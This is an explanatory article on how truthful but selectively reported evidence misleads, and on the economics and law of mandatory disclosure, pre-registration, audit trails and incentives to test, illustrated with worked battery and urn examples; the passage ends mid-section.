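# Mandatory Disclosure, Pre-registration and Audit Trails as Remedies for Truthful Selective Persuasion

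## How a report that is true can still mislead

Truthful selective persuasion means influencing a decision with true statements chosen from a larger set of findings. A drug company may run several trials and publicize only the one that went well. A researcher may analyze the same data in a dozen ways and write up only the version that worked. *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) also gives the examples of journalists, who choose which news about a political candidate to print, and defense lawyers, who choose which evidence to present in court. The audience can come away with a wrong belief even when every statement in the report is true.

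Several institutions try to prevent true reports from misleading by making people disclose what they investigated as well as what they found. Securities law requires companies to publish certain facts about their business. Registries publicly list clinical trials before anyone knows the results. Scientists increasingly file their plans in advance, some laws require people to look for certain facts, and some organizations keep logs of how they reached a conclusion.

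Economists model selective reporting as a game between a sender and a receiver. The sender investigates, reports, and wants a particular decision. The receiver reads the report and decides. An investigation is any test, trial, analysis or query that could produce evidence on the question. Much of the theory assumes hard evidence, meaning findings that the receiver can check, which rules out fraud because the sender can withhold findings but cannot fake them.

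### One test and four tests

Suppose a manufacturer wants a buyer to believe that a new battery outlasts the old one. The buyer at first thinks the claim is as likely to be true as false. A test of the battery comes out positive 80% of the time if the claim is true and 20% of the time if it is false.

The manufacturer runs the test once, gets a positive result and shows it to the buyer. She should revise her belief by Bayesian updating, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence. The rule combines her starting belief (the prior) with how likely a positive result is if the claim is true and if it is false. Out of 1,000 claims like this one, 500 are true and yield 400 positive tests, while 500 are false and yield 100. So 400 of the 500 positive tests come from true claims, and her belief should rise from 50% to 80%.

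Now suppose the manufacturer may test up to four times, stops at the first positive, and shows only that one. A true claim fails to produce a positive in four attempts with probability 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.0016, so it produces one with probability 0.9984. A false claim fails four times running with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.4096, so it produces a positive with probability 0.5904. The correct belief after seeing a positive result is therefore

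0.9984 / (0.9984 + 0.5904) ≈ 0.63.

The buyer sees the same page in both cases, with one positive result from a test that is 80% accurate. Each test is as accurate as before, but a seller whose battery claim is false now gets a positive result to show 59% of the time instead of 20%.

The 63% figure is an average over sequences of results that the buyer cannot tell apart. The odds start even, and each positive result multiplies the odds in favor of the claim by four, while each negative result divides them by four. A buyer who could see the whole sequence would hold very different beliefs depending on when the positive result arrived.

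| The positive result came on | Negative results not shown | Correct belief given the full record |
|---|---|---|
| Test 1 | 0 | 80% |
| Test 2 | 1 | 50% |
| Test 3 | 2 | 20% |
| Test 4 | 3 | 6% |

The more times the manufacturer can test, the less the buyer learns from a positive report. If he can test up to ten times, the correct belief after one positive falls to 53%, barely above where she began. She can make these corrections only if she knows or can guess how many tests he allows himself.

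If the manufacturer could have run four tests but reports no results, the probability that the claim is true drops to about 0.4%. This inference is the basis of what economists call unraveling, the argument that receivers treat silence as bad news, so every sender ends up disclosing. Here, though, the manufacturer has nothing favorable to report only about one time in five, because repeated testing usually produces a favorable result.

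Testing is hidden if the receiver cannot see how much of it was done, and observable if she can. *Strategic private experimentation* (Felgenhauer and Schulte, 2014) models a sender who gathers imperfect signals one after another, out of the receiver's sight, and may hide the unfavorable ones. *Experimentation and Manipulation with Preregistration* (Felgenhauer, 2021) uses the same numbers as the battery example to study researchers and journal editors. In *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (2026), the receiver learns that an additional experiment took place only if the sender discloses its outcome, so she cannot count the missing ones.

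Selective reporting can happen without any one sender planning it. In *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, Ioannidis (2005) calculated the probability that a claimed finding is true when several independent teams study the same question and readers notice whichever team gets a positive result. With even prior odds, four teams, and 20% false positive and false negative rates, that probability is 63%, even if each team ran one test and reported it honestly.

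Farina and colleagues tested whether people make the correction when they have the information to do it, using 414 students in New York. A student in the role of sender saw the color of an urn, red or yellow, and some balls drawn from it, each marked with a letter from A to D. A was most common in the red urn and D in the yellow one. The sender could show a limited number of balls to a receiver, who then guessed how likely the urn was to be red. Senders earned more when the guess was higher, whatever the true color. If the sender draws one ball and may show one, the predicted correlation between the urn's color and the receiver's guess is 0.48. If the sender draws fifty and may show only one, it falls to 0.05, since fifty balls from either urn will almost always include an A. Receivers grew more skeptical as the number of balls drawn increased, but they remained too optimistic. The experimenters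 had told them that number, which readers of real reports seldom know.

### Significance and the 5% rate

Scientific papers seldom state a test's accuracy in the terms used above. Many report a p-value, which is the probability, under a specified statistical model, that a summary of the data would be at least as extreme as the one observed. The model usually includes a null hypothesis, often that there is no effect. By convention, many fields call a result "statistically significant" when the p-value is below 0.05. If there is no effect and the researcher runs a single analysis fixed in advance, the result will be significant about 5% of the time. This false-positive rate corresponds to the 20% chance of a positive test on a bad battery.

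In the American Statistical Association's *The ASA Statement on p-Values*, Wasserstein and Lazar explain that a p-value is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true. That probability also depends on how likely the hypothesis was before the study. Ioannidis gives the example of a search through 100,000 gene variants, of which about ten affect the risk of schizophrenia. Suppose the study has a 60% chance of detecting each real one. A variant that just crosses the 0.05 threshold is then about twelve times as likely to be real as it was before the study, but the probability is still only 12 in 10,000.

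The 5% false-positive rate holds for one analysis. A researcher who runs 20 independent analyses on pure noise has about a 64% chance (1 − 0.95^20) of getting at least one significant result. Trying many analyses and reporting one that came out as wanted is called specification search, or p-hacking.

Real analyses of one dataset overlap, so the false-positive rate rises more slowly with each extra attempt than it would if they were independent, but it still rises fast. In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) simulated 15,000 samples of random data and applied choices that psychologists commonly made. Choosing between two related outcome measures or their average raised the false-positive rate from 5% to 9.5%. Adding ten more observations per group when the first attempt failed gave 7.7%. Choosing whether to control for gender gave 11.7%, and choosing whether to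 drop one of three experimental conditions gave 12.6%. A researcher who used all four would find a significant effect in random data 61% of the time.

The same three psychologists demonstrated this with real experiments. In one, 20 undergraduates listened either to the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or to an instrumental track, then gave their birth dates and their fathers' ages. After adjustment for the father's age, the students who had heard the Beatles song were nearly a year and a half younger than the others (p = 0.040). This effect is impossible, since a song cannot change a listener's birth date, but the participants were real, the statistics were legitimate and the write-up was truthful.

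### Why a ban on lying does not reach this conduct

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the most widely accepted definition of a lie as a statement that the speaker believes to be false, made to another person with the intention that the other person believe it. Under this definition, a truthful statement meant to mislead is not a lie, and neither is saying nothing. In the encyclopedia's example, Mary's boyfriend asks whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino that week. She answers that Valentino has had mononucleosis for two weeks, which is true, but she went out with him the night before. Philosophers call such a statement a palter. The manufacturer who shows one positive test out of four does much the same thing.

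Some philosophers would widen the definition to cover any statement made in order to deceive, or even withholding information with that aim. A wider ban would catch Mary but few of the psychologists whom Simmons and colleagues had in mind, because those researchers did not mean to deceive anyone. Simmons and colleagues trace the problem to honest ambiguity about how best to analyze data, combined with a desire for a significant result. In the roughly 30 articles they surveyed, the cutoffs for discarding implausibly slow reaction times ranged from 1 to 5 seconds, and each was defensible. A researcher who chooses the cutoff that produces a significant result can sincerely believe that it was the right one.

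American perjury law follows the narrow definition. In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), the owner of a film company had given an answer under oath that was literally true but did not respond to the question and arguably misled by implication. The U.S. Supreme Court held that this was not perjury and that the questioner is responsible for drawing out the full truth. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's guidance page *Perjury Cases*, the jury considers only whether the witness believed his answer to be true, not whether he meant to mislead. The rule makes sense in a courtroom, where an opposing lawyer can press the witness further. The buyer of the battery cannot do the same because she does not know that there are three other tests to ask about.

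In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court distinguished half-truths, which are true as far as they go but leave out critical qualifying information, from pure omissions, where the speaker says nothing. Rule 10b-5(b), the main federal rule against misleading investors, covers outright falsehoods and half-truths but not pure omissions. A company that advertised one good test and hid three bad ones would arguably have told a half-truth. But the rule helps investors only after somebody learns of the hidden tests, and the company controls that information.

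### What an institution can force into the open

A rule about statements applies only to what the sender chose to say. Remedies for selective reporting expose part of the larger set of information the sender chose from, and they differ in which part they expose.

| What comes into the open | Institution that aims at it | What the battery buyer would learn |
|---|---|---|
| That an investigation exists | Registration, as in clinical-trial registries: a public, dated entry made before the results are known | Four tests took place |
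| What the sender planned | Pre-analysis plan: a registered statement of which outcomes the sender will analyze, and how | How many tests he meant to run and what would count as a positive |
| What the sender found | Results reporting for registered trials; disclosure rules in securities law | Three negatives and a positive |
| Every step the sender took | Audit trail: a dated record, kept so that others can check it | Each test in order, including any that he abandoned or ran differently |

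In the battery example, the buyer would only need to know that the tests exist. If she sees four entries in a registry and one published positive result, she can infer that the other three tests failed, because the manufacturer stops at his first success. Her belief falls to 6% even though no one has shown her a negative result. The inference works because each test can be read in only one way.

Nelson, Simmons and Simonsohn (2017), in *Psychology's Renaissance*, argue that psychologists misunderstood for decades why journals contained almost no failed studies. The old explanation was that researchers left them in a file drawer. Nelson and colleagues think that researchers instead usually reanalyzed the data until something worked and published that result, so the drawers hold relatively few failed studies and a great many failed analyses of published ones. A registry of studies would have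 listed nearly all of that work but exposed little of the problem. A pre-analysis plan addresses it by committing researchers to one analysis before they see the data, which restores the meaning of the 5% false-positive rate.

A duty to publish findings can fail if it covers only some of them. In the urn experiment, senders who had drawn one ball and could show one did so only 66% of the time, so requiring them to show a ball would have changed what receivers saw. The same rule would have made no difference to senders who had drawn ten or fifty balls and could show one, because they almost always showed one anyway, and chose a good one. A duty to report results therefore has to cover every investigation, and somebody has to know which investigations took place. This is why clinical-trial rules require registration as well as results reporting.

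The record of every step is the most demanding of these objects. Wasserstein and Lazar ask researchers to disclose how many hypotheses they explored, every decision about data collection, every analysis and every p-value, and they call p-values from selectively reported analyses "essentially uninterpretable". In an interview for Retraction Watch's *We're using a common statistical test all wrong* (2016), Ron Wasserstein extended the list to everything researchers did with the data, including whether they averaged or combined groups. Simmons and colleagues proposed a lighter version in which authors list all their variables and conditions in the paper. They conceded that it would not help against willful deception, since the authors write the list themselves. An audit trail is meant to close that gap by recording the steps as they happen. Its value depends on integrity, meaning nobody can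 alter an entry unnoticed, and completeness, meaning nothing is missing.

All four kinds of exposure depend on the sender having investigated. The federal disclosure item at issue in *Macquarie*, for example, requires companies to report "known trends or uncertainties" that are reasonably likely to affect their revenues. A manufacturer who suspects that his battery is poor can avoid having anything to report by never testing it. The law can address this by imposing a duty to investigate certain facts. Under the doctrine of willful blindness, a court can also treat someone who deliberately avoided learning a fact he believed was probably true as if he had known it.

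## Voluntary disclosure with skeptical and trusting receivers

Mandatory disclosure would be pointless if senders revealed everything voluntarily. According to an economic argument from 1981, they will do so if receivers are suspicious enough of silence. The case for mandatory disclosure therefore depends on where that argument fails.

### Unraveling

In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) asked what a disclosure law could add to a law against lying. He assumed a seller cannot lie but can be as vague as he likes. His example is a monopolist selling boxes of apples. Buyers can see that a box holds at most 100 apples, and they know the seller has counted them. If the seller says "at least six", they should conclude there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If he says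 nothing, they should conclude the box is empty. Paul Milgrom independently reached the same result in the same year.

Suppose the battery manufacturer has measured exactly how long his battery lasts. Depending on the result, the battery is worth $0, $25, $50, $75 or $100 to the buyer, who thinks each value equally likely. The manufacturer can show her the measurement or keep quiet.

1. If no manufacturer showed a measurement, she would pay the average, $50. A manufacturer whose battery is worth $75 or $100 would do better by showing his.
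2. Silence now means $0, $25 or $50, so she pays $25 for a battery without a measurement. The manufacturer with the $50 battery shows his too.
3. Silence now means $0 or $25, so she pays $12.50, and the manufacturer with the $25 battery speaks up.
4. Only worthless batteries remain, and she pays nothing for them.

The argument does not depend on competition or repeat business. Grossman chose a single seller who will never meet the buyer again because that seller has the most to gain from misleading her. He also extended the argument to qualities that are hard to check, such as how well a car is built. The seller can guarantee the car against breakdown instead of disclosing its quality directly, and buyers will take anything less than a full warranty as a sign of poor quality.

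Each step assumes that the buyer knows the measurement exists, that she can understand and check it, that showing it costs the seller nothing, and that she infers the worst when the seller withholds it.

The simplest of these assumptions to drop is that disclosure is free. Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* traces this case to a 1983 model by the accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia. Suppose the battery could be worth any amount from $0 to $100, all equally likely, and publishing the measurement costs $10. Manufacturers with batteries worth less than $20 will stay silent. Their batteries are worth $10 on average, so the buyer pays $10 for them. A manufacturer with a $20 battery ends up with $10 whether he publishes or not. Forcing everyone to publish would help nobody, because the buyer already pays a fair average price for undisclosed batteries, and each manufacturer who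 had kept quiet would be left with less than $10.

### When the sender may have nothing to show

In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asked why managers withhold information such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price without changing the firm's future earnings. Economists now associate his paper with the answer that investors cannot be sure the manager has a forecast, so a manager with bad news can pass for one with no news.

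The battery example shows how much bad news a manufacturer can hide this way. Publishing is free again, and the battery is still equally likely to be worth any amount from $0 to $100, so it is worth $50 on average. The manufacturer has measured its value with probability *p*. If he hasn't, he cannot prove that he hasn't. Let *t* be the price the buyer pays when the manufacturer publishes nothing. A manufacturer who has measured the battery will publish the result if it is worth more than *t* and hide it if it is worth less, so *t* is also the disclosure threshold.

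Silence comes from two groups. Manufacturers who never measured make up a share 1 − *p* of the total, and their batteries average $50. Manufacturers who are hiding a result make up a share *p* × *t*/100, and their batteries average *t*/2. The price of a silent battery has to equal the average over both groups:

*t* = [(1 − *p*) × 50 + *p* × (*t*/100) × (*t*/2)] / [(1 − *p*) + *p* × *t*/100]

The solution is *t* = 100 × √(1 − *p*) / (1 + √(1 − *p*)).

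If *p* is 75%, the threshold is $33.33. Out of 100 manufacturers, 25 never measured, 25 measured and hide the result, and 50 publish. Batteries are worth $50 on average from those that never measured and $16.67 on average from those that hide the result, so $33.33 is the right price for a battery from a silent manufacturer. The buyer reasons correctly, yet she overpays the manufacturers that hide their results and, on average, underpays those that never measured.

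| Chance that the manufacturer has measured | Disclosure threshold | Share of silent manufacturers who are hiding a result |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $41 | 29% |
| 75% | $33 | 50% |
| 90% | $24 | 68% |
| 99% | $9 | 90% |
| 100% | $0 | None: everyone with a battery worth anything publishes |

Full unraveling returns only when the buyer is certain that the measurement exists. Even when the buyer is 99% sure, about one in eleven manufacturers who have measured still benefits from hiding the result.

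The same ambiguity protects a manufacturer who tests repeatedly. In the earlier example, a buyer who saw no result and knew that he could have run four tests put the chance that his claim was true at about 0.4%. If she thinks it just as likely that he never tested, the correct figure is about 42%. A law requiring him to reveal whatever evidence he holds has the same problem, because outsiders cannot tell a manufacturer who breaks it from one who never tested. Trial registries address this by making the existence of a trial public. The duty to disclose can also discourage him from testing at all.

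### Customers who cannot understand a disclosure

Fishman and Hagerty (2003), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure in Markets with Informed and Uninformed Customers*, dropped the assumption that every customer understands what the seller discloses. In earlier models, a disclosure law had no useful role because either sellers disclosed anyway or nobody preferred to have the law. Fishman and Hagerty showed that if too few customers can understand a disclosure, the seller may not make one. A law that compels disclosure then benefits the customers who understand it, doesn't affect the others, and harms the seller.

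In a hypothetical example of how this can happen, a manufacturer sells a battery to 100 customers at a single price. The battery is equally likely to be worth $100 or nothing, and it costs him nothing to make. Thirty customers can read a test report, but the other 70 can't tell a good report from a bad one.

If the seller publishes nothing, everyone will pay $50, and he earns $5,000. If the battery is good and he publishes the report, he could raise the price to $100, but only the 30 people who can read the report would buy, and he would earn $3,000. Keeping the price at $50 would again earn him $5,000, so he gains nothing by publishing.

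Suppose a law now requires the manufacturer to publish the report. If the battery is good, he still charges $50, and the 30 buyers who can read the report get a $100 battery for half its value. If it is worthless, those 30 don't buy, and he earns $3,500 from the rest. The 70 who cannot read the report still pay $50 for a battery worth $50 on average, so the readers' gain comes entirely from the manufacturer.

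With 60 readers instead of 30, a manufacturer with a good battery would earn $6,000 by publishing and charging $100, so he would disclose without a law requiring it. Fishman and Hagerty therefore expect disclosure mandates where product information is relatively hard to understand.

### How people behave in experiments

The theory so far assumes that buyers reason correctly about silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in a simple sender-receiver game. Senders disclosed favorable information and withheld unfavorable information. How much they withheld depended on how they expected receivers to act, and their expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not skeptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback. Buyers of real products may never find out what a silent seller was hiding, so they have little chance to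 learn. A VoxEU column on voluntary disclosure concludes that policymakers should help customers "understand the sound of silence".

Farina and colleagues measured the error in an urn experiment. When the sender drew one ball and could choose whether to show it, receivers overestimated the probability that the urn was red by an average of about 5 points on a 100-point scale if they saw the ball and about 10 points if they saw nothing. When the sender drew three balls and could show all of them, the error was nearly 15 points for receivers who saw none and not significant for those who saw all three.

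When senders had more balls than they could show, receivers adjusted for the selection, but not enough. After seeing an A, they guessed 82% on average if the sender had drawn one ball, which is correct, and 64% if the sender had drawn fifty. When senders could show one ball out of ten or fifty, guesses averaged 10 to 12 points too high.

Receivers made errors of about the same size whether evidence was hidden or hand-picked. But they encountered hidden evidence only about a third of the time in games where concealment was the only possible distortion, and hand-picked evidence almost every time in the others. Farina and colleagues therefore conclude that selection often distorts communication more than concealment does. They can explain the pattern by assuming that some receivers reason correctly while others take what they see at face value and infer nothing from silence.

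Not all senders exploited this. In the last 15 rounds, 56% of them chose the best evidence available at least 80% of the time. A minority, whom Farina and colleagues call deception averse, showed good letters when the urn was red but avoided showing them when it was yellow. They earned less money as a result. In the game with three balls to show out of ten, they averaged 32 points a round, against 60 for senders who always picked the best evidence. They also made communication more informative than the theory predicts. These senders could hold back because they knew the urn's color. A company that knows only its own test results has less information for judging whether a good result is misleading.

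*Communication with Partially Verifiable Information* (Burdea, Montero and Sefton, 2018) tests whether receivers can protect themselves by choosing what to check. Each sender got two cards numbered from 1 to 9. The receiver should accept if the cards added up to at least 11, but she could see only one of them. When senders chose the card, they almost always showed the higher one, so the receiver's best reply was to accept only if it was 7 or above. Receivers did not follow this rule consistently and earned significantly less than they could have. They earned about the same when they chose the card themselves as when senders chose it.

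Expected skepticism can still influence senders. In the experiment in *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning*, senders who could report two attributes instead of one disclosed more bad news because they expected receivers to be suspicious if one attribute was missing. However, receivers did not become more skeptical.

### Choosing where to look

A sender can also select before any result exists, by choosing where to run the investigation. Degan, Li and Xie (2019), in *Persuasion Bias in Science*, tested this in the laboratory with a simplified version of a model by Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen. A treatment either works or fails at each of two sites, with even odds. A researcher runs a trial at one site, and an evaluator who sees only the result decides whether to approve the treatment for both. She should approve if the average effect across the two sites, scored from 0 to 1, is likely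 to exceed her cost of approval.

In one version, the researcher chooses blindly between two sites. In the other, he first learns whether the treatment works at one of the sites. He runs the trial there if it does and at the other site if it doesn't, so the trial fails only if the treatment fails at both.

| How the researcher chooses | Chance of a successful trial | Expected average effect after a success | Expected average effect after a failure |
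|---|---|---|---|
| Blindly | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| With advance knowledge | 3/4 | 2/3 | 0 |

An evaluator who does not realize that the researcher had advance knowledge will keep using the figures in the top row and will be too optimistic after either result.

In theory, advance knowledge can hurt a researcher who faces a rational evaluator. Suppose the evaluator's cost of approval is 0.7. She would approve a success from a researcher who chose his site blindly, since 3/4 exceeds 0.7, but reject one from a researcher who could use advance knowledge to choose it. In the laboratory, the researcher always benefited from advance knowledge. The predicted losses depend on evaluators fully discounting successes for this selection, and the evaluators' behavior departed significantly from the theory.

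Evaluators sometimes gained from the researcher's advance knowledge, as the theory predicted. A failed trial became much more informative, which helped evaluators who were inclined to approve or were roughly neutral. Those inclined to reject were worse off, because they could infer less from a success than before.

Site selection also happens outside the laboratory. Degan and colleagues cite Hunt Allcott's finding about Opower, an energy-conservation program. The sponsoring company chose the first ten sites for its randomized trials, and the results there substantially overstated the average effect at the next 101 sites.

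### Whether compulsory disclosure helps

Mandatory disclosure could help receivers who are too trusting of silence, but it made little difference when Farina and colleagues simulated it for the game with one ball, where silence was the only way to mislead. The correlation between receivers' guesses and the urn's color was 0.32 with or without a mandate. It rose only to 0.34 when they also assumed that receivers would, on average, interpret a ball correctly once they knew the sender had to show it. The gain was small partly because a mandate also forces deception-averse senders to show balls that they would have held back as misleading.

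Letting senders show more can help. When senders had ten balls, increasing the number they could show from one to three raised the correlation in the actual experiment from 0.26 to 0.62. With fifty balls, the same change made no significant difference.

Mandates can also change what senders do besides report. Farina and colleagues cite a study which found that report cards on cardiac surgery led providers to avoid high-risk patients, and that sicker patients fared worse. *Mandatory vs. voluntary disclosure in the dynamic market for lemons* (Aghamolla and Matsuno, 2026) models a seller who may hide news about past trades. Buyers learn less than they would under a mandate, but overall welfare can be higher because the freedom to withhold changes the seller's incentives.

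The legal scholars Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010), in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, criticize disclosure laws much more broadly. They searched the statutes of California, Michigan and Illinois and found several hundred disclosure requirements, on subjects ranging from payday loans to dog breeders. After surveying the empirical research, they concluded that such laws generally fail. For such a law to work, lawmakers have to choose the right facts, businesses have to assemble and present them properly, and readers have to find, understand and use them. They also argue that disclosure laws drive out better regulation. In a summary of their 2014 book, *More Than You Wanted to Know*, Ben-Shahar wrote that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good".

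*Defending Disclosure*, in The Regulatory Review, argues that Ben-Shahar and Schneider's book overreaches and ignores many situations in which mandates seem to work. The economists Hotz and Xiao point to two such cases. Hospitalizations for food-borne illness fell after restaurants had to post hygiene grades, and high-fat salad dressings lost sales after nutrition labels became compulsory. Both disclosures are short and easy to compare, unlike the loan terms the book describes.

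Their critique also covers standard information that the law requires businesses to give ordinary people facing unfamiliar choices, such as a mortgage or cancer surgery. A disclosure can help people who never read it if somebody else does. Bond rating agencies, for example, condense extensive financial information into a grade. In the battery example with 30 readers, a reviewer who published a reliable verdict on the test report would inform the other 70 customers. More than half of the customers could then recognize a good battery, and its manufacturer would have a reason to publish the report voluntarily.

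Farina and colleagues note that a grade loses some of the information behind it, and that somebody has to be able to verify it. A reviewer can also judge only the evidence she receives. If the manufacturer sends her one successful test and leaves out three failures, her verdict will mislead all 100 customers.

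## How a duty to disclose reduces the incentive to test

A firm that must disclose whatever it finds has less reason to test. Dranove and Jin (2010), in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, give the example of a drug company that limits its studies of side effects because it would have to disclose all the findings. The company obeys the law, but the public learns less. Models in which the seller already knows how good the product is, like Fishman and Hagerty's, leave out this effect.

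Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, compared mandatory and voluntary disclosure when each firm chooses whether to pay for a test that reveals how harmful its product is. As in Dye's argument, buyers cannot tell whether a silent firm has tested. A firm that hasn't tested could not prove it by hiring an auditor, because the auditor could never be sure the firm wasn't hiding a report. The state can find out at least some of the time, since it can subpoena records and compel testimony. Polinsky and Shavell acknowledge some tension between assuming that a firm cannot prove it hasn't tested and assuming that the state can sometimes find out.

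### An example in which the mandate wins

Suppose each firm has a product that costs $50 to make and is equally likely to be worth $100 or $40 to every buyer. The firm doesn't know which unless it tests. Testing costs $10 for half the firms and $30 for the other half. Each firm sells one unit for whatever buyers expect it to be worth.

Under mandatory disclosure, buyers know that a firm with no result to show has not tested, so they pay the average value, $70, and the firm earns $20. A firm that tests has an even chance of finding that its product is worth $100, which earns it $50. Otherwise the product is worth $40, less than it costs to make, so the firm drops it and earns nothing. Testing therefore earns the firm $25 on average before the cost of the test, only $5 more than not testing. The cheapest test costs $10, so no firm tests.

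Under voluntary disclosure, suppose that only the firms whose test costs $10 use it. Out of 100 firms, 50 never test, 25 find a good product and publish the result, and 25 find a bad one and keep quiet. The 75 products without a published result are worth (50 × $70 + 25 × $40) / 75 = $60 on average, so buyers pay $60 for them and a silent firm earns $10. Before the cost of the test, a firm that tests earns $50 after good news and $10 after bad news, or $30 on average. Testing therefore raises average earnings by $20, which is more than the $10 test costs but less than the $30 one, so only the firms with the $10 test use it, as supposed.

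The extra testing lowers total surplus, which is the product's value to the buyer minus the cost of making and testing it. Surplus averages $20 per firm under the mandate. Under voluntary disclosure, every firm still makes and sells its product, but half of them also spend $10 on a test, so the average falls to $15. The tests would save money if they stopped firms from spending $50 to make products worth $40, but a firm that finds it has such a product makes it anyway and sells it for $60.

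### Why firms test more when they can stay silent

Polinsky and Shavell express the value of testing in terms of a firm's profit, π(*h*), when buyers expect the product to do harm *h*. Under mandatory disclosure, testing is worth

E[π(*h*)] − π(E[*h*]),

which is the average profit once the harm is known minus the profit when buyers assume average harm. Under voluntary disclosure, let *s* be the harm that buyers expect from a silent firm. Testing is then worth

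P(*h* < *s*) × (E[π(*h*) | *h* < *s*] − π(*s*)),

which is the chance of good news multiplied by the average extra profit from publishing it.

The second value is always larger because, under voluntary disclosure, a firm that tests can hide a bad result, and buyers suspect a firm that doesn't test of hiding one. In the example, voluntary disclosure raises the earnings of a firm that tests from $25 to $30, before paying for the test, and lowers the earnings of a firm that doesn't from $20 to $10. So $10 of the $15 difference in the value of testing comes from buyers' suspicion.

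Trusting buyers weaken the incentive to test. If they kept paying $70 for a product with no published result, a test would be worth $15 to the firm instead of $20. The same firms would test, but buyers would overpay by $10 on average for each product without a published result.

### When good news brings in new customers

In the example, all buyers value the product equally, so firms sell it with or without a good test result. Publishing a good result raises the price but not the number of sales. Polinsky and Shavell show that voluntary disclosure can be better than mandatory disclosure when buyers value the product differently.

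Their example, scaled up to 100 customers, has a product that costs nothing to make. Ninety customers value it at $5 and ten at $7, before subtracting the harm it does them, which is either $4 or $6. The firm must charge everyone the same price. A test costs $20 for half the firms and $100 for the rest.

Suppose the harm is $6 three times out of four and $4 otherwise. The expected harm is then $5.50, so the 90 ordinary customers won't buy an untested product. The firm sells to the ten keen customers at $1.50 each and earns $15. If a published test shows that the harm is $4, the firm can charge $1, sell to all 100 customers and earn $100. If it shows $6, the firm sells only to the ten keen customers at $1 each and earns $10. Under a mandate, a firm that tests therefore earns $32.50 on average, which is $17.50 more than it earns without testing. The test costs $20, so the firm doesn't run it.

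Society would gain $22.50 from the same test, more than the test costs. The firm cannot collect the whole gain because, when the result is good, the keen customers pay $1 for something worth $3 to them. Polinsky and Shavell calculate that when demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, a firm under a mandate captures exactly half the social value of a test.

Voluntary disclosure makes up the shortfall because customers' suspicion lowers the price of an untested product to about $1.29, which raises the value of a test to the firm to about $21.80. Firms with the $20 test now use it, and a quarter of them find that the harm is low and sell to 90 more customers. Average surplus rises from $15 to $16.25. Firms that hide bad news don't reduce overall surplus in this case, because only the keen customers buy from a silent firm, and the product is worth having for them even if the harm is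 $6.

If the harm is instead $4 four times out of five, the mandate again gives the better outcome. The test is now worth $22 to a firm under a mandate, so half the firms test with or without one. Under voluntary disclosure, firms that find high harm conceal it, and 90 customers buy a product that does them more harm than good.

| Example | Firms that test under a mandate | Firms that test under voluntary disclosure | Average surplus under a mandate | Average surplus under voluntary disclosure |
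|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical buyers | None | Half | $20 | $15 |
| Different buyers, harm usually high | None | Half | $15 | $16.25 |
| Different buyers, harm usually low | Half | Half | $79 | $70 |

These examples prove that either regime can be better, but not how often each one is. Polinsky and Shavell looked for a simple condition that separates the cases and could not find one. Mandatory disclosure would be better if a regulator could also compel the right amount of testing, but Polinsky and Shavell think regulators know too little to do this well.

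### Enforcement can also discourage testing

In practice, regulators catch only some of the firms that break a disclosure mandate. *The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules* (Dahm, González and Porteiro, 2017) models an agency that runs its own check whenever a firm publishes nothing. The check detects some bad products, and the agency then fines any firm that knew its product was bad and kept quiet.

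Stricter enforcement leads firms to hide fewer results, but it also discourages testing. A larger expected fine reduces the value of being able to hide bad results, which makes testing less attractive. Enforcement checks also reassure buyers about the products that pass them, which helps firms that never tested.

Suppose the agency catches half of all bad products in the $100-or-$40 example. An untested product that passes the agency's check has a two-thirds chance of being good, so it sells for $80 instead of $70. Untested products pass three-quarters of the time, and the firm drops the rest, so a firm that never tests earns $22.50 on average. A firm that tests and reports honestly still earns $25 on average before paying for the test. The agency's check therefore cuts the value of the firm's own test from $5 to $2.50.

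Dahm and colleagues conclude that the best policy may tolerate some selective reporting, even if more checks would cost the agency nothing. If selectively reported evidence is valuable enough to society, the best fine may also be below the maximum possible.

### When the firm pays for the harm

Under strict liability, a firm must compensate customers for the harm its product does, however careful it was. Polinsky and Shavell show that mandatory and voluntary disclosure then have the same effect.

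The first example illustrates this if the product is worth $100 to everyone but does $60 of harm half the time. A buyer who knows the firm will compensate her fully pays $100 whatever the test shows, so the firm gains nothing by hiding a result from her. An untested product earns the firm $100 − $50 − $30 = $20 on average. If a test shows that the product is harmful, the firm drops it, because selling it would lose $10. Testing is therefore worth $5 to the firm on average, whether or not it must publish the result.

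Testing is worth the same to a firm under strict liability as under the mandate. Strict liability makes firms act on bad news that they might otherwise hide, but it does not give them a stronger reason to look for it. In Polinsky and Shavell's example with high harm, the test would again be worth $17.50 to the firm, so the firm would not pay $20 for it.

A negligence rule, which holds a firm liable only if it took too little care, does not make the choice between disclosure regimes matter less. Firms take enough care to avoid liability, so customers bear whatever harm remains.

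The equivalence under strict liability holds only if customers cannot use the information. Polinsky and Shavell note that this changes if customers can protect themselves, for example by taking a drug with meals. The firm would then want to publish even bad news, because it pays for the harm that customers fail to avoid. Full compensation is also unrealistic if customers cannot prove what harmed them or the firm cannot afford to pay. Readers misled by a selectively reported scientific paper usually have no claim for compensation.

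### Free tests and tests with no use

A disclosure mandate can suppress testing even if sellers can test for free, which is the case Matthews and Postlewaite (1984) studied in *The Economics of Quality Testing and Disclosure*.

Suppose the $100-or-$40 product costs only $30 to make, so even the $40 version is worth making, and any firm can test it for free. If disclosure is voluntary, buyers assume that every firm has tested. They conclude that a firm that stays silent has a $40 product, so every firm with a $100 product publishes its result, as in Grossman's unraveling argument.

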